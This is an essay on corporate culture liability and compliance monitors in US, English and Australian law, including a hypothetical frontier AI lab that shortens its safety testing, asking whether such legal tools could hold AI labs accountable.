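# Can corporate culture liability and compliance monitors hold frontier AI labs accountable?

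## How the law blames a company, and what a compliance monitor does

Under corporate liability, a company is legally responsible for crimes and other wrongs, separately from the people who work for it. The usual penalty is a fine, since a company can't be imprisoned. Lawmakers and prosecutors have added two tools that deal with how a company works internally. One is liability for corporate culture, meaning the attitudes, rules, practices and incentives that shape how people in a company actually behave. The other is the compliance monitor, an outsider, usually paid by the company, who checks its reforms and reports to a court, prosecutor or regulator. Both tools developed around banks, manufacturers and utilities, long before anyone considered using them on the companies that build the most advanced AI.

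### Whose guilty mind?

Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty mind, meaning the offender acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. A company has no mind of its own, so to convict one, a court needs a rule of attribution, which determines whose acts and state of mind count as the company's.

Suppose a factory that makes gas valves must pressure-test every batch and sign a certificate that it did so. With a truck waiting, a shift supervisor skips the test and signs anyway. If the offence is knowingly issuing a false safety certificate, the supervisor is guilty, but is the company guilty too?

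A US federal court would almost certainly hold the company criminally liable. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is liable if the employee acted within the scope of their duties and meant at least partly to benefit the company (Department of Justice, 2008). Signing certificates was the supervisor's job, and getting the truck away on time helped the factory, which is enough however junior the supervisor was. Dervan (2020), in *Corporate Criminal Liability, Moral Culpability, and the Yates Memo*, remarks on how easily liability attaches, and traces this partly to the doctrine's origin in tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. Because guilt is so easy to establish, the main dispute in the United States is over what prosecutors choose to do about it.

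English courts took the opposite approach. Under *Tesco v Nattrass*, a House of Lords decision of 1971, a company commits an offence of this kind only if the guilty person is its "directing mind and will". Medcroft and Sagan (2023) point out that the company therefore cannot be guilty unless an individual is. The Law Commission, in *Corporate criminal liability*, says that only a small number of directors and senior managers qualify. In a 2018 case against Barclays, which Slaughter and May cite, even the chief executive and the finance director did not qualify on the facts. The valve maker would escape conviction under this rule, but a two-person workshop whose owner signed the same certificate would not, so the rule bore hardest on small firms.

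Parliament has since widened the class. According to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*, a law firm's briefing, a 2023 Act made companies liable for economic crimes that a senior manager commits, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to all offences. The extension took effect on 29 June 2026 and applies where the manager acts within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, as rradar's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or who actually controls them. An English court could probably now convict the valve maker if its head of production ordered the supervisor to sign, but it still could not if the supervisor acted alone.

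Suppose instead that the night shift leaves the batch for the day shift to test, the day shift assumes the night shift tested it, and the clerk who signs the certificate trusts a form that the software fills in by default. Nobody knew the certificate was false, so there is no guilty person for either the American or the English rule to apply to. Some US courts have added together what different employees knew, but others have refused. Hill and Shapira (2026), in *Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture*, observe that large organisations split work into so many pieces that a series of blameless acts can add up to blameworthy conduct.

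Organisational fault addresses that problem by blaming the company for its own systems or culture, rather than attributing one employee's guilt to it. A court would ask whether managers tolerated missed tests, whether bonuses depended only on shipping dates, and what happened to the last person who complained. Australia's federal criminal code contains a provision of this type. Organisational fault is harder to prove, however, because the prosecutor has to show what the company's culture was.

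### Signs of a bad culture, and how to fake a good one

Hill and Shapira sort the available tools into a two-by-two grid, by whether liability is criminal or civil and whether it falls on the company or on individuals. For the valve maker, the grid would look like this.

| | Criminal | Civil |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Prosecutors charge the valve maker | A regulator seeks a penalty, or an injured customer sues |
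| Individuals | Prosecutors charge the supervisor, or the executive who set the bonuses | Shareholders sue the directors, on the company's behalf, for failing to oversee safety |

The law can punish the company, its junior staff or its executives, but each option has a weakness. Large companies can absorb most fines as a cost of doing business, as Hill and Shapira note in a summary for Oxford's law faculty. Junior staff often feel unable to resist pressure from above, or see giving in as loyalty. The judge who jailed a Volkswagen engineer over the emissions fraud called him "too loyal" to the firm. Executives shape that pressure but are far removed from the act, and prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt what the executives knew.

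Hill and Shapira see the most unused promise in the bottom right-hand box. Delaware law, which governs most large US corporations, gives directors an oversight duty to set up reporting on central risks and respond to warnings. For years courts dismissed nearly every claim that directors had breached this duty. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose listeria outbreak had killed three people, because the board had no record of discussing listeria. But the standard of proof remains high, and a Delaware law of March 2025 restricted shareholders' access to the internal documents these suits depend on.

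Not every disaster points to a bad culture. Hill and Shapira set aside the isolated lapse, and also the business that exists to break the law. They reserve the term for companies with legitimate business and a well-funded compliance programme that keep offending anyway, and they look for three signs. Wells Fargo, the US bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, showed all of them:

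- Misconduct was pervasive. Management blamed a few overzealous employees, but the bank had dismissed more than 5,300 people over unauthorised accounts between 2011 and 2016, some of whom had tried to raise the alarm.
- Incentives were perverse. Tellers earning $12.40 an hour on average could not afford to miss aggressive sales targets.
- Stated values and practice had come apart. The bank's published values put the customer's needs ahead of selling, its handbook banned the practice, and it ran a whistleblower hotline.

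These signs come from post-mortems, so they provide little evidence of how many companies have aggressive targets and high-minded value statements but never produce a scandal. They are also easier to apply afterwards than before, and even afterwards people disagree. Hill and Shapira attribute the loss of the space shuttle Challenger mainly to a technical failure and a run of bad decisions under pressure, but a well-known study by the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the launch decision to NASA's habit of accepting known defects as normal.

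Their more troubling warning is that outsiders can hardly define a company's unwritten norms, let alone measure them, so enforcement officials rely on what they can observe, such as a compliance programme or a handbook policy. Insiders know this and spend their money on those things. The result is cosmetic compliance, meaning policies and programmes that look sound to outsiders but do not change conduct. In the 1990s, US sentencing guidelines offered leniency to companies with effective compliance programmes, and many companies seemed to buy the outward features to get it. Officials responded by telling prosecutors to assess culture as well, which brought back the problem of observing it. At the valve factory, cosmetic compliance would be a new training video and a poster about testing, with the shipping bonus left in place.

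### From investigation to release

Suppose US prosecutors open an investigation of the valve maker. The company will probably hire outside lawyers to run an internal review and share the findings, since cooperation counts in its favour later. If it also came forward voluntarily and fixed the problem, it may escape altogether: under a policy that the Department of Justice announced in March 2026, prosecutors decline such cases unless certain aggravating circumstances are present. Otherwise, apart from a trial, there are three forms of resolution, which Galeotti (2025), in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, a memo to the department's Criminal Division, tells prosecutors to consider case by case:

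- In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors bring no charge while the company keeps agreed terms.
- In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they file the charge in court but suspend it, and drop it at the end if the company has complied.
- In a guilty plea, the company accepts a conviction. The judge passes sentence and can add probation, a period in which the company must obey conditions that the court sets.

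Agreements became popular partly because a conviction can destroy a company. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after its indictment, putting 28,000 people out of work. In *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, a 2009 study that drew on interviews with monitors, regulators and compliance consultants, Ford and Hess report that some critics think the agreements let companies escape conviction for their crimes, while others think prosecutors use them to extract whatever they like from companies too frightened to refuse. Only the government and the company negotiate the agreements, so employees, investors and the people at risk have no say, and some agreements never become public.

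An agreement normally requires the company to cooperate, report further misconduct and improve its compliance programme, and often to make a payment and admit the facts. In his memo, Galeotti limits agreements to three years in all but exceedingly rare cases and tells prosecutors to keep checking whether they can end them early.

Monitors are optional. A companion memo, *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025), lists what prosecutors must consider before requiring one: the risk that serious misconduct will recur, whether another regulator can provide the oversight, the state of the company's compliance programme and culture, and whether the company has tested its controls. If prosecutors still want a monitor, the company nominates three to five candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one. A standing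 committee votes on the choice, and the Deputy Attorney General's office must approve it. Candidates certify that they have no ties to the company, and the company promises not to employ the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends.

The company pays the monitor, but the same memo caps hourly rates and requires the department to approve the cost of each phase of work. These limits respond to a long-standing complaint about fees. The monitor at a New Jersey medical university, for example, billed $5.8 million after six months, more than the university had allegedly overcharged the public insurer Medicaid. The agreement defines the monitor's task, and the monitor, the company and prosecutors must meet at least twice a year. Because the company nominates and pays the monitor, there is an obvious conflict of interest. Ford and Hess's interviewees thought that concern for their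 professional reputation kept monitors honest, and at least one case supports them. Frederick Lacey, a former judge, first advised the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb at its own invitation, then became its monitor, and later recommended that it dismiss the chief executive who had hired him.

A monitor first writes a work plan that sets out whom to interview and which documents to read. The monitor then conducts the interviews, makes recommendations in a written report, and usually checks each year whether the company has followed them. The reports go to the company and the prosecutors and are rarely published. Ford and Hess place monitors on a scale of four roles. An Advisor only gives advice on a compliance programme, and an Auditor verifies that the company keeps its promises. An Associate also works alongside managers on the changes. The Autocrat is at the far end of the scale. One example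 is Richard Breeden at the telecoms company WorldCom, who had a say in choosing directors and even in which buyer should get the company. Whether a monitor acted as an Auditor or an Associate depended more on personal approach than on the agreement's wording.

Monitorships tend to neglect corporate culture. Under their own guidance, prosecutors were supposed to consider it when deciding whether to charge a company, yet Ford and Hess found that almost no agreements mentioned it in the monitor's instructions. One monitor told them it was hard even to know what the term meant. Another, whose instructions also left it out, dealt with it almost daily. Monitors' backgrounds may explain some of this. Of 40 monitors on a list the department gave Congress in 2008, 23 were former prosecutors, who know bribery or fraud law better than they know how a workplace runs. The interviews are old and cannot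 show how much conduct improved, but they do show monitorships drifting towards what is visible, when they are supposed to look beyond it.

At the end of the term, company leaders certify under penalty of law that the compliance programme works, and prosecutors drop the charge or let the NPA lapse. If prosecutors decide that the company has broken the terms, they can extend the agreement or prosecute, typically with the company's admissions as evidence.

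Some monitors answer to a judge. US courts have long appointed outsiders to oversee reform of prisons, schools and mob-controlled labour unions, with powers ranging from reporting to deciding disputes. These monitors get their authority from a court order, so the judge can enforce compliance directly, and their reports often enter the public record. A monitor under a DPA or NPA gets its authority from a contract, and prosecutors decide whether the company has kept to it. The division between the two is not always clear. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers sometimes select a monitor themselves and sometimes recommend one to the court or its probation office, and Assefi (2025) builds this distinction into the division's procedure in *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases*.

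### The same problem at a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs commonly publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers the lab tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The dangers usually include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the promised responses range from tighter security to holding a model back. But the lab writes the framework, runs most of the tests and can amend the text. It also makes the critical decisions about how long to test, whether a worrying result crosses a threshold and whether staff may already use the model internally, all before the public has anything to examine. An outsider who doubts the lab's account of an unreleased model needs the lab's permission to examine it, whereas an inspector who doubts a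 valve certificate can take a valve off the shelf and repeat the test.

A published framework is therefore just the kind of visible marker that Hill and Shapira distrust, though it may also be perfectly sincere. What separates the two is the lab's safety culture, the part of its corporate culture that decides whether people raise safety concerns and whether anyone with power listens and acts. The older cases from other industries are the best available evidence on whether law can reach that far, and four questions make them comparable:

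1. What triggered the law? Most of these powers wait for a death, a fraud or a broken promise, and some AI harms could be too large to wait for.
2. What could outsiders see, and did they see it early enough to matter?
3. What changed in people's conduct, as opposed to the paperwork?
4. What happened when the pressure ended, once the agreement had expired or the monitor had gone home?

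## Australia: fault found in a company's culture

Australia's federal Parliament wrote organisational fault into its general criminal law in 1995. Under Part 2.5 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code, a prosecutor can prove a company's guilty mind from its culture, even if no director or senior manager took part in the offence. In 2002, the legal scholars Jonathan Clough and Carmel Mulhern called this arguably the most sophisticated model of corporate criminal liability in the world. The fullest account of how the model fared is the Australian Law Reform Commission's report *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020), which covers the law as of 1 April 2020.

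A bad culture is not itself a crime under the Code. A federal offence has physical elements, such as an act or its result, and usually a fault element for each, such as intention or recklessness. Culture is one way to prove the fault element. Because a fault element alone is not an offence under the Code, a prosecutor needs an offence that Parliament has created elsewhere.

### How the Code builds a company's guilt

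The physical element of an offence is easy to prove against a company. Section 12.2 attributes it to the company if an employee, agent or officer commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their job or authority, which is close to the American rule.

Fault is harder to establish. Under section 12.3, a company has the necessary intention, knowledge or recklessness if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. The section lists four ways to prove authorisation or permission, and courts may accept others.

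| Route | What the prosecutor proves |
|---|---|
| Board | The directors carried out the conduct with the required state of mind, or authorised or permitted the offence |
| High managerial agent | The same, for someone whose duties are so responsible that their conduct can fairly be taken as company policy. The company escapes if it proves that it exercised due diligence |
| Bad culture | The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance with the relevant provision |
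| Missing culture | The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance with the relevant provision |

Corporate culture here means "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company as a whole, or in the part of it where the offence occurred. A prosecutor could rely on the habits of one department. Courts weigh two listed factors along with anything else relevant: whether a high managerial agent had authorised the same or a similar offence before, and whether the employee who committed this one had reasonable grounds to expect that such a manager would have authorised or permitted it. The second factor lets courts look beyond a company's written rules, because employees can reasonably expect managers to tolerate a breach if the company doesn't take those rules seriously.

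The committee that drafted the Code gave the example of workers who know they will lose their jobs unless they take the guards off their machines, in breach of safety law, to meet the production schedule. In the committee's view, even if nobody ordered this, the company would be guilty of intentionally breaching safety law, or of reckless endangerment if its culture tacitly authorised workers to disregard a serious risk of injury.

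Two disputes about the wording affect how far this liability extends. The first is whether an individual employee must still be guilty. Section 12.3 refers to a company permitting "the commission of the offence", and on a strict reading an offence exists only if some individual committed all of it, guilty mind included. The valve maker whose two shifts each assumed the other had run the test would then not be liable, although organisational fault is meant to cover such cases. Other lawyers read the section as allowing the fault to lie in the culture alone. The second dispute is over what a bad culture proves. Clough and Mulhern thought that proving permission automatically establishes the required state of mind. The ALRC disagreed, saying that the permission must still amount to intention, knowledge or recklessness, whichever the offence requires.

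Section 12.4 covers negligence separately and may suit many safety failures better. It lets a court add together the conduct of any number of employees and judge the company's conduct as a whole. Evidence of negligence can include inadequate supervision or a failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people who need it. The offence must be one for which negligence is enough, and the company must have fallen so far short of a reasonable standard that it deserves criminal punishment.

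### One acquittal

The ALRC knew of one case in which a court had considered the culture provisions. In *R v Potter & Mures Fishing*, heard in Tasmania's Supreme Court in 2015, prosecutors alleged that a fishing company had failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance with a ban on dishonestly influencing federal officials. Chief Justice Blow directed the jury to acquit the company because the offence's fault element was dishonesty, and section 12.3 covers only intention, knowledge and recklessness. The jury therefore did not have to decide what the company's culture was like. Blow also found it curious that a single rule or policy could amount to a corporate culture.

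A company's culture could seldom be at issue in a federal prosecution. In the ten years to June 2019, the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, who brings most serious federal cases, began 580 prosecutions against companies and 28,361 against individuals. Only 13 of the 580 were for offences in the Code. The rest came under other statutes, many of which exclude Part 2.5. The commission reviewed 25 statutes that matter most to companies and found that most exclude Part 2.5. It counted 3,117 offences in the 25 statutes that a company could commit, from market manipulation to failing to tell the regulator about a change in office hours.

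Part 2.5 consists only of rules for attributing conduct and fault. It does not let regulators inspect a company beforehand or courts supervise it afterwards, so outsiders learn about the culture only if investigators already have an offence to pursue. The ALRC thought the risk of liability might encourage companies to improve their cultures. That is plausible, but one directed acquittal is a weak deterrent. The federal prosecutor told the commission, however, that it was relying on corporate culture in cases then under way.

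### Why prosecutors hardly used it

The best-documented reason is that other statutes exclude the provisions. The minister who introduced the Code told Parliament in 1995 that Part 2.5 would be the basis of liability "if no other basis is provided", so it was only a default. It came into force for all federal offences on 15 December 2001. That year, the government excluded it from fisheries law to keep the old rules working as before. The parliamentary library asked what the policy reason was, and later Parliaments do not seem to have pursued the question. The financial services chapter of the Corporations Act also excludes Part 2.5, although a royal commission into the banks blamed much of their misconduct on culture.

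Most of the excluding statutes instead use the TPA Model, a rule copied from the Trade Practices Act 1974. It attributes to the company the conduct and state of mind of a director, employee or agent acting within their authority. Prosecutors find this easier because they can concentrate on one person.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the commission suggested that the uncertainty of the culture concept had not helped prosecutors. Jeremy Gans, a professor of criminal law at Melbourne, called this "just supposition" in *Submission* (2019), because two-thirds of the statutes the commission had picked out exclude Part 2.5. He is right that nobody can judge Part 2.5 by cases in which the law forbade its use. But he also allowed that the exclusions might reflect regulators' lack of confidence in it, in which case the two explanations, difficulty and exclusion, partly overlap. The 13 prosecutions under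 the Code also mean that there were some opportunities to use it, though few.

The claim that a company's culture is hard to prove is itself difficult to demonstrate. The prosecutor has to prove the culture beyond reasonable doubt, show that it existed at the time and connect it to the provision that the company broke. Crofts (2019), a legal scholar who sat on the commission's advisory committee, concluded that the provisions could establish blameworthiness but had failed in practice because they were hard to enforce. Yet judges regularly make findings about culture when they set penalties. For example, two Japanese shipping lines, Nippon Yusen and Kawasaki Kisen, pleaded guilty to cartel offences, and the judge found that the cartel appeared to be part of the culture in the relevant part of each company. Senior managers had known about it, taken part and hidden it.

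A court would probably have convicted both companies on that evidence by the managerial route anyway. It shows that a court can recognise a culture of deliberate crime from documents and witnesses, but a company where everybody means well and testing keeps getting cut back is a harder case. In 2020 Justice Lee, ruling on a civil case against the financial company AMP, called a culture of compliance "an amorphous concept". He added that it had to go beyond expensive systems and staff with "governance" in their job titles.

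The remaining explanation is that regulators prefer civil penalties, which are fines they can win on a lower standard of proof and without a criminal conviction. Of 133 publicly reported proceedings between January 2015 and March 2020 under laws administered by Australia's competition and consumer regulator, only 10 were criminal. These figures show the preference, but they cannot show that the regulator considered a culture case and turned it down, because competition law is one of the areas that exclude Part 2.5.

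By contrast, prosecutors often charge companies with workplace safety offences. In Victoria, 137 of the 151 safety prosecutions that finished in 2018–19 were against companies. State safety laws place a duty on the employer and make it an offence to leave a risk unaddressed, so a prosecutor does not have to attribute anyone's state of mind to the company or wait for an injury. Australian prosecutors are evidently willing to charge companies when legislators write the offence with companies in mind.

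### Two proposals for repair

The ALRC could not tell from one case whether the culture provisions worked, so Recommendation 7 in its *Recommendations* gives the government two options.

Option 1 keeps culture as a route to fault and repairs the drafting:

- A company would have to permit only the relevant physical element, so that no employee need have committed the whole offence.
- The definition would refer to attitudes, policies and rules in the plural, to end arguments about whether one rule is a culture.
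- Any officer, employee or agent acting within their authority would replace the high managerial agent, and the company could defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions.
- The missing-culture route would go.

Option 2 replaces section 12.3 with a version of the TPA Model. A company would be at fault if someone acting within their authority had the guilty state of mind and either engaged in the conduct or directed, agreed to or consented to it. Culture would matter only indirectly, when the company tried to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions.

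The case against Option 1 is delay, since the ALRC conceded that investigators and courts might need years to work out how to use the provision, while companies paid for advice on a rule that nobody understood. Lawyers disagreed over the ALRC's decision to drop liability for failing to build a culture of compliance. A group of young lawyers from New South Wales argued that liability should not be based on a culture that does not exist, and the commission agreed. Allens, a large law firm, saw value in telling companies that they must build a culture of compliance or risk conviction. Dropping this form of liability might make little difference in practice, since a company that never built such a culture will often have one that tolerated breaches.

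Option 2 has a worse problem with large organisations, because one person must still hold the guilty state of mind. The two-shift valve maker would again escape conviction. Crofts thought the commission had not made the case for the TPA Model and needed to show that it would work against large organisations. A government review had rejected the model in 1990 because it considered the rule "too draconian" as a general basis for criminal liability, though the defences were narrower then.

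Gans was criticizing an earlier draft of Option 2, which would have made companies responsible for any "associate" who performed services for them. He said this could include the company's plumber and called it "quite literally liability by association". The final version dropped the term and limited the rule to people acting within their authority or under the direction of someone acting within theirs. His other objection applies to both final options, because both require a company to prove that it took precautions. The commission reasoned that the company knows best what it did. Gans replied that the state can compel documents and testimony, that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, and that a company may no longer know what it did once staff leave and files disappear.

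He proposed three tiers instead. Part 2.5 would remain the default, and Parliament could mark particular offences for a stricter rule, with or without a due diligence defence. This would make legislators decide openly how much protection a company deserves for each offence, but it would not by itself make culture easier to prove.

Parliament has since created an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, through the Crimes Legislation Amendment (Combatting Foreign Bribery) Act 2024. Like Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, it does not require proof of the company's state of mind.

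### Reading a company's purpose from its systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, wanted to keep the culture provisions. In a submission that the ALRC quotes, she argued that they could cover business practices that are "inherently apt" to produce misconduct, whereas rules that depend on finding one guilty person encourage companies to spread knowledge and responsibility thinly. She has since developed this argument into a model called systems intentionality, in which a court infers a company's purpose from the systems it runs.

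Suppose a company's billing software keeps charging customers after they cancel, and the company leaves it running through months of complaints. On Bant's approach, the company intends what the system reliably does, even if no employee decided to cheat anyone, because a system is a chosen way of getting something done. The evidence would be the billing rules, the complaint log and the decision to change nothing, which investigators can establish more easily than an attitude.

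Bant's model makes it hard to tell a predatory system from a broken one. Both produce the same result at first, and only the company's response to warnings shows which it is, so the model is more convincing for repeated harm than for a first disaster. England's Law Commission examined both Bant's model and the culture model when it reviewed corporate crime, but included neither in the options it gave the government.

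Australia's High Court considered similar facts in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A vocational college had removed two checks from its enrolment process that protected people from being signed up for unsuitable courses and government loans. The court upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct. The change to the system was central to the case, as Bant's approach would suggest. But the case was civil, and there was also evidence of what the college's managers knew, so it does not settle whether a system alone could establish criminal intent.

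### A lab that shortens its tests

A hypothetical frontier lab in Australia promises in its safety framework to test each model for dangerous capabilities for six weeks before launch. It allows three weeks for one model, ten days for the next, and four days for the one after that. When testers ask for more time, managers say the launch date is fixed, and they move one persistent tester to another team. After the third model launches, a user disables the safety controls at a chemical plant with the model's help, and the resulting leak injures forty people.

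To charge the lab, prosecutors need an offence. Suppose Parliament has made it a crime to release an AI model that causes serious injury, but has not specified a fault element. By default, the Code then requires prosecutors to prove that the lab intended to release the model and was reckless about the injury. Recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without justification.

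An employee with authority released the model on purpose and with management's approval. Section 12.2 therefore attributes the act to the company, and intention is easy to show. If an AI agent working on its own had committed the harmful act, lawyers would first have to argue about whether a section written for employees, agents and officers covers software.

Prosecutors must prove that the release caused the injury. The lab will answer that the attacker caused it by freely choosing to commit a crime. The Code does not define causation, so the court would turn to the wording of the offence and to the common law. The case could fail on causation even if the lab's culture was very bad.

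A prosecutor could try to prove the company's recklessness through its directors or senior managers. The case through the directors is weak because they saw one slide, which listed testing as complete. The head of research may have read a tester's warning. If her duties are senior enough, her awareness of the risk could count as the company's. The lab could then try to prove due diligence, using its published safety framework as its first piece of evidence.

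Prosecutors could try to prove recklessness through the lab's culture. Cutting the tests before every launch is a practice, so it meets the definition of corporate culture. The employee who approved the release could reasonably expect managers to permit it, because they had done so twice before. But prosecutors must show that the practice led to a breach of the offence provision, and breaking the lab's own six-week promise is not enough. If a full six weeks of testing would have found nothing, the practice may have made no difference.

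Prosecutors would also have to prove that the lab was aware of the risk, because on the commission's reading its tacit permission must amount to recklessness. A lab that tests for four days may know less about the danger than one that tests for six weeks, and a shorter test leaves less evidence that anyone saw the risk. They would have to rely on messages in which testers warned that they could not rule out the model helping with an attack. An offence based on negligence would avoid this problem, because section 12.4 would let the court add up the rushed tests, the ignored requests and the slide that left them out.

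Without the invented offence, prosecutors would have nothing to charge, because the lab has broken only a promise it wrote for itself. This would be true even if they had the shrinking timetable, the testers' messages and the story of the colleague whom managers moved. They would need some other crime that the culture could help to prove. If a statute made it an offence to knowingly give a federal agency a false certificate, and the lab had certified that it ran the full six weeks, culture might help to prove that the lab knew this was false. Parliament could also copy workplace safety law and place a duty on labs to test adequately. The four-day test would then be the offence, and prosecutors would not need to prove the injury or the culture.

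## United Kingdom: corporate manslaughter and failure to prevent fraud

The United Kingdom has two kinds of offence that Parliament wrote for organisations. Corporate manslaughter, created in 2007, applies when gross failures in the way an organisation is run cause a death. A failure-to-prevent offence applies when someone acting for a company commits a crime, unless the company had reasonable procedures to stop it. Parliament created offences of this kind for bribery in 2010 and for fraud in 2023. Prosecutors use evidence about how a company works to prove its guilt in a manslaughter trial, whereas the company uses such evidence to defend itself in a failure-to-prevent trial.

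### Manslaughter without a guilty individual

When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, 193 people died, but the manslaughter prosecution of its operator failed. Roper explains in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (2022) that to convict a company under the "directing mind" rule, prosecutors had to prove that one senior person was personally guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence, and courts refused to add together the failings of several people. Prosecutors indicted 30 companies under the old law and won convictions against eight, all of them small.

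The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, in force since April 2008, removed the need to prove an individual guilty in order to convict an organisation. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. The duty must be one that the law of negligence recognises, such as an employer's duty to its staff or a supplier's to its customers. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of the organisation.

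The way senior management ran the activities must also be a substantial element in the breach. Senior management covers much the same people as the newer senior manager rule does, those with significant roles in running all or a substantial part of the organisation. Prosecutors can combine the failings of several senior managers, even if none of them was grossly negligent alone.

Suppose a valve bursts and kills a customer, and it came from the factory where each shift assumed the other had done the pressure test. The company can now be convicted of corporate manslaughter even though nobody knew the certificate was false. Prosecutors would have to show that the handover arrangements between shifts were grossly inadequate and that senior managers were substantially to blame for them.

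Section 8 sets out how a jury decides whether a breach was gross. Jurors must consider whether the organisation broke any health and safety law related to the breach and, if so, how serious the failure was and how much risk of death it posed. They may consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" in the organisation probably encouraged the failure or led people to tolerate it. They may also consider official safety guidance and anything else they think relevant.

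This wording is close to Australia's definition of corporate culture, but it is used to help show how bad a breach was, which is easier than showing what the company intended or knew. However, the British clause concerns breaches of health and safety law, and a frontier lab could cut its model tests short without breaking that law. A jury could still consider the lab's habits as another relevant matter, but only if somebody had died and the judge had found that the lab owed that person a duty of care.

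### Why the convicted companies are small

Cotswold Geotechnical was the first company convicted, in 2011. It had eight employees and one director, who was on site shortly before an unsupported pit collapsed on a geologist. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had already warned the company about such pits. The court fined it £385,000, and it went into liquidation.

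By April 2021, Roper had counted 42 prosecutions and 29 convictions across the UK. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which covers only England and Wales, also reports 29 convictions, from 40 prosecutions between 2011 and 2023, in *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter*. The matching totals are a coincidence, because five of Roper's convictions were in Northern Ireland and the CPS table covers a longer period. The CPS later told the safety campaigner Mick Holder that there had been 32 convictions by June 2024 (Holder, 2024, *Deadly oversight*). The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) mentions two later guilty pleas, by a day nursery and by UK Athletics, the sport's governing body, which brings the total for England and Wales to at least 34 convictions in 18 years.

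Of the 29 companies in Roper's count, 86 per cent had a turnover of £10 million or less. The only large company, defined in the sentencing guideline as one with a turnover above £50 million, was CAV Aerospace, convicted in 2015. The average fine was just over £300,000, rising to just under £400,000 after a new guideline took effect in February 2016. The highest fine was £1.2 million, in a case with two counts of manslaughter. Fines under the Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* guideline can run from £180,000 to £20 million and depend heavily on turnover, so the modest averages partly reflect the size of the defendants.

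Many commentators blame the senior management test for the absence of large companies from corporate manslaughter cases. The bigger a company is, the harder it is to show that any one part of it is substantial. Two parliamentary committees that examined the draft bill imagined a death in a factory after a failure by very senior management. If the factory were the company's only one, the company would be liable, but if it were one of ten, the company might escape liability. The Law Commission had proposed an offence based on management failure, without this test.

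Roper thinks the main cause is the easier option that health and safety law gives prosecutors, not the test. Under that law they need only show that an employer exposed people to an unreasonable risk, and HSE prosecutions succeed about 92 per cent of the time. In several cases against large companies, prosecutors accepted a guilty plea to a safety offence and left the manslaughter charge on file. Courts have had little occasion to interpret the test, because 20 of the 29 convicted companies pleaded guilty. The test has also not stopped prosecutors from charging large organisations, as five of the 13 defendants that avoided conviction were large or very large.

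Safety offences can also bring large fines. The British Safety Council's *Is the corporate manslaughter regime now redundant* reports that courts imposed more than 70 fines above £1 million for these offences in the three years after the 2016 sentencing guideline.

These explanations are hard to separate. The senior management test helps make the greater offence difficult to prove, which gives prosecutors more reason to accept a plea to the lesser one. Defendants' resources also matter. One National Health Service (NHS) trust spent nearly £500,000 on a successful defence, while some tiny companies never entered a plea. On Roper's figures, prosecutors won convictions against one of the six large organisations they charged and 28 of the 36 others, but six cases are too few to show which obstacle mattered most.

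In June 2025, after deliberating for more than 125 hours, a jury also acquitted North East London NHS Foundation Trust of corporate manslaughter over the death of a patient detained in a mental health hospital. It convicted the trust of a health and safety offence. The barristers Sikand and Briggs, in *Criminal Law in Healthcare (Part 1)*, suggest that the more layers an organisation has, the harder it is to identify its senior management and trace a death to their decisions. Frontier labs have fewer layers than the NHS, but they also split responsibility for a model among many teams.

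### Slow investigations and little reform

Police can learn a great deal about the inside of an organisation once somebody has died. In the UK Athletics case, part of a throwing cage killed a para-athlete during training in July 2017. The Metropolitan Police's *National sports body sentenced for corporate manslaughter* describes how detectives reviewed more than 1,500 documents, took 160 witness statements and consulted experts on subjects from corporate governance to the cage's design. The judge fined UK Athletics £350,000 in June 2026.

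The Act also lets a court make a remedial order, which requires a convicted organisation to correct deficiencies in its safety policies, systems or practices, and may require it to send a regulator evidence that it has done so. Disobeying the order is a further offence. A court can make an order only if the prosecution asks for one, and by 2021 no court had done so. Roper sees this as a sign that the wider system works, since inspectors should have ordered improvements long before the trial. Often there is no company left to reform, as 16 of the 29 convicted companies later went into liquidation or came off the companies register, and some had stopped trading before they were sentenced.

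Deaths at work in Great Britain fell from 247 in 2006/07 to 111 in 2019/20. Roper does not credit the Act for the fall. Workplaces had been getting safer for decades, the economy had moved towards less dangerous service jobs, and Covid-19 lockdowns affected the last figure. The Act may have helped keep the trend going, but nobody can measure how much.

### Failure to prevent bribery

Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if a person associated with it, such as an employee or overseas agent, pays a bribe to win or keep business for it. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone senior knew. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

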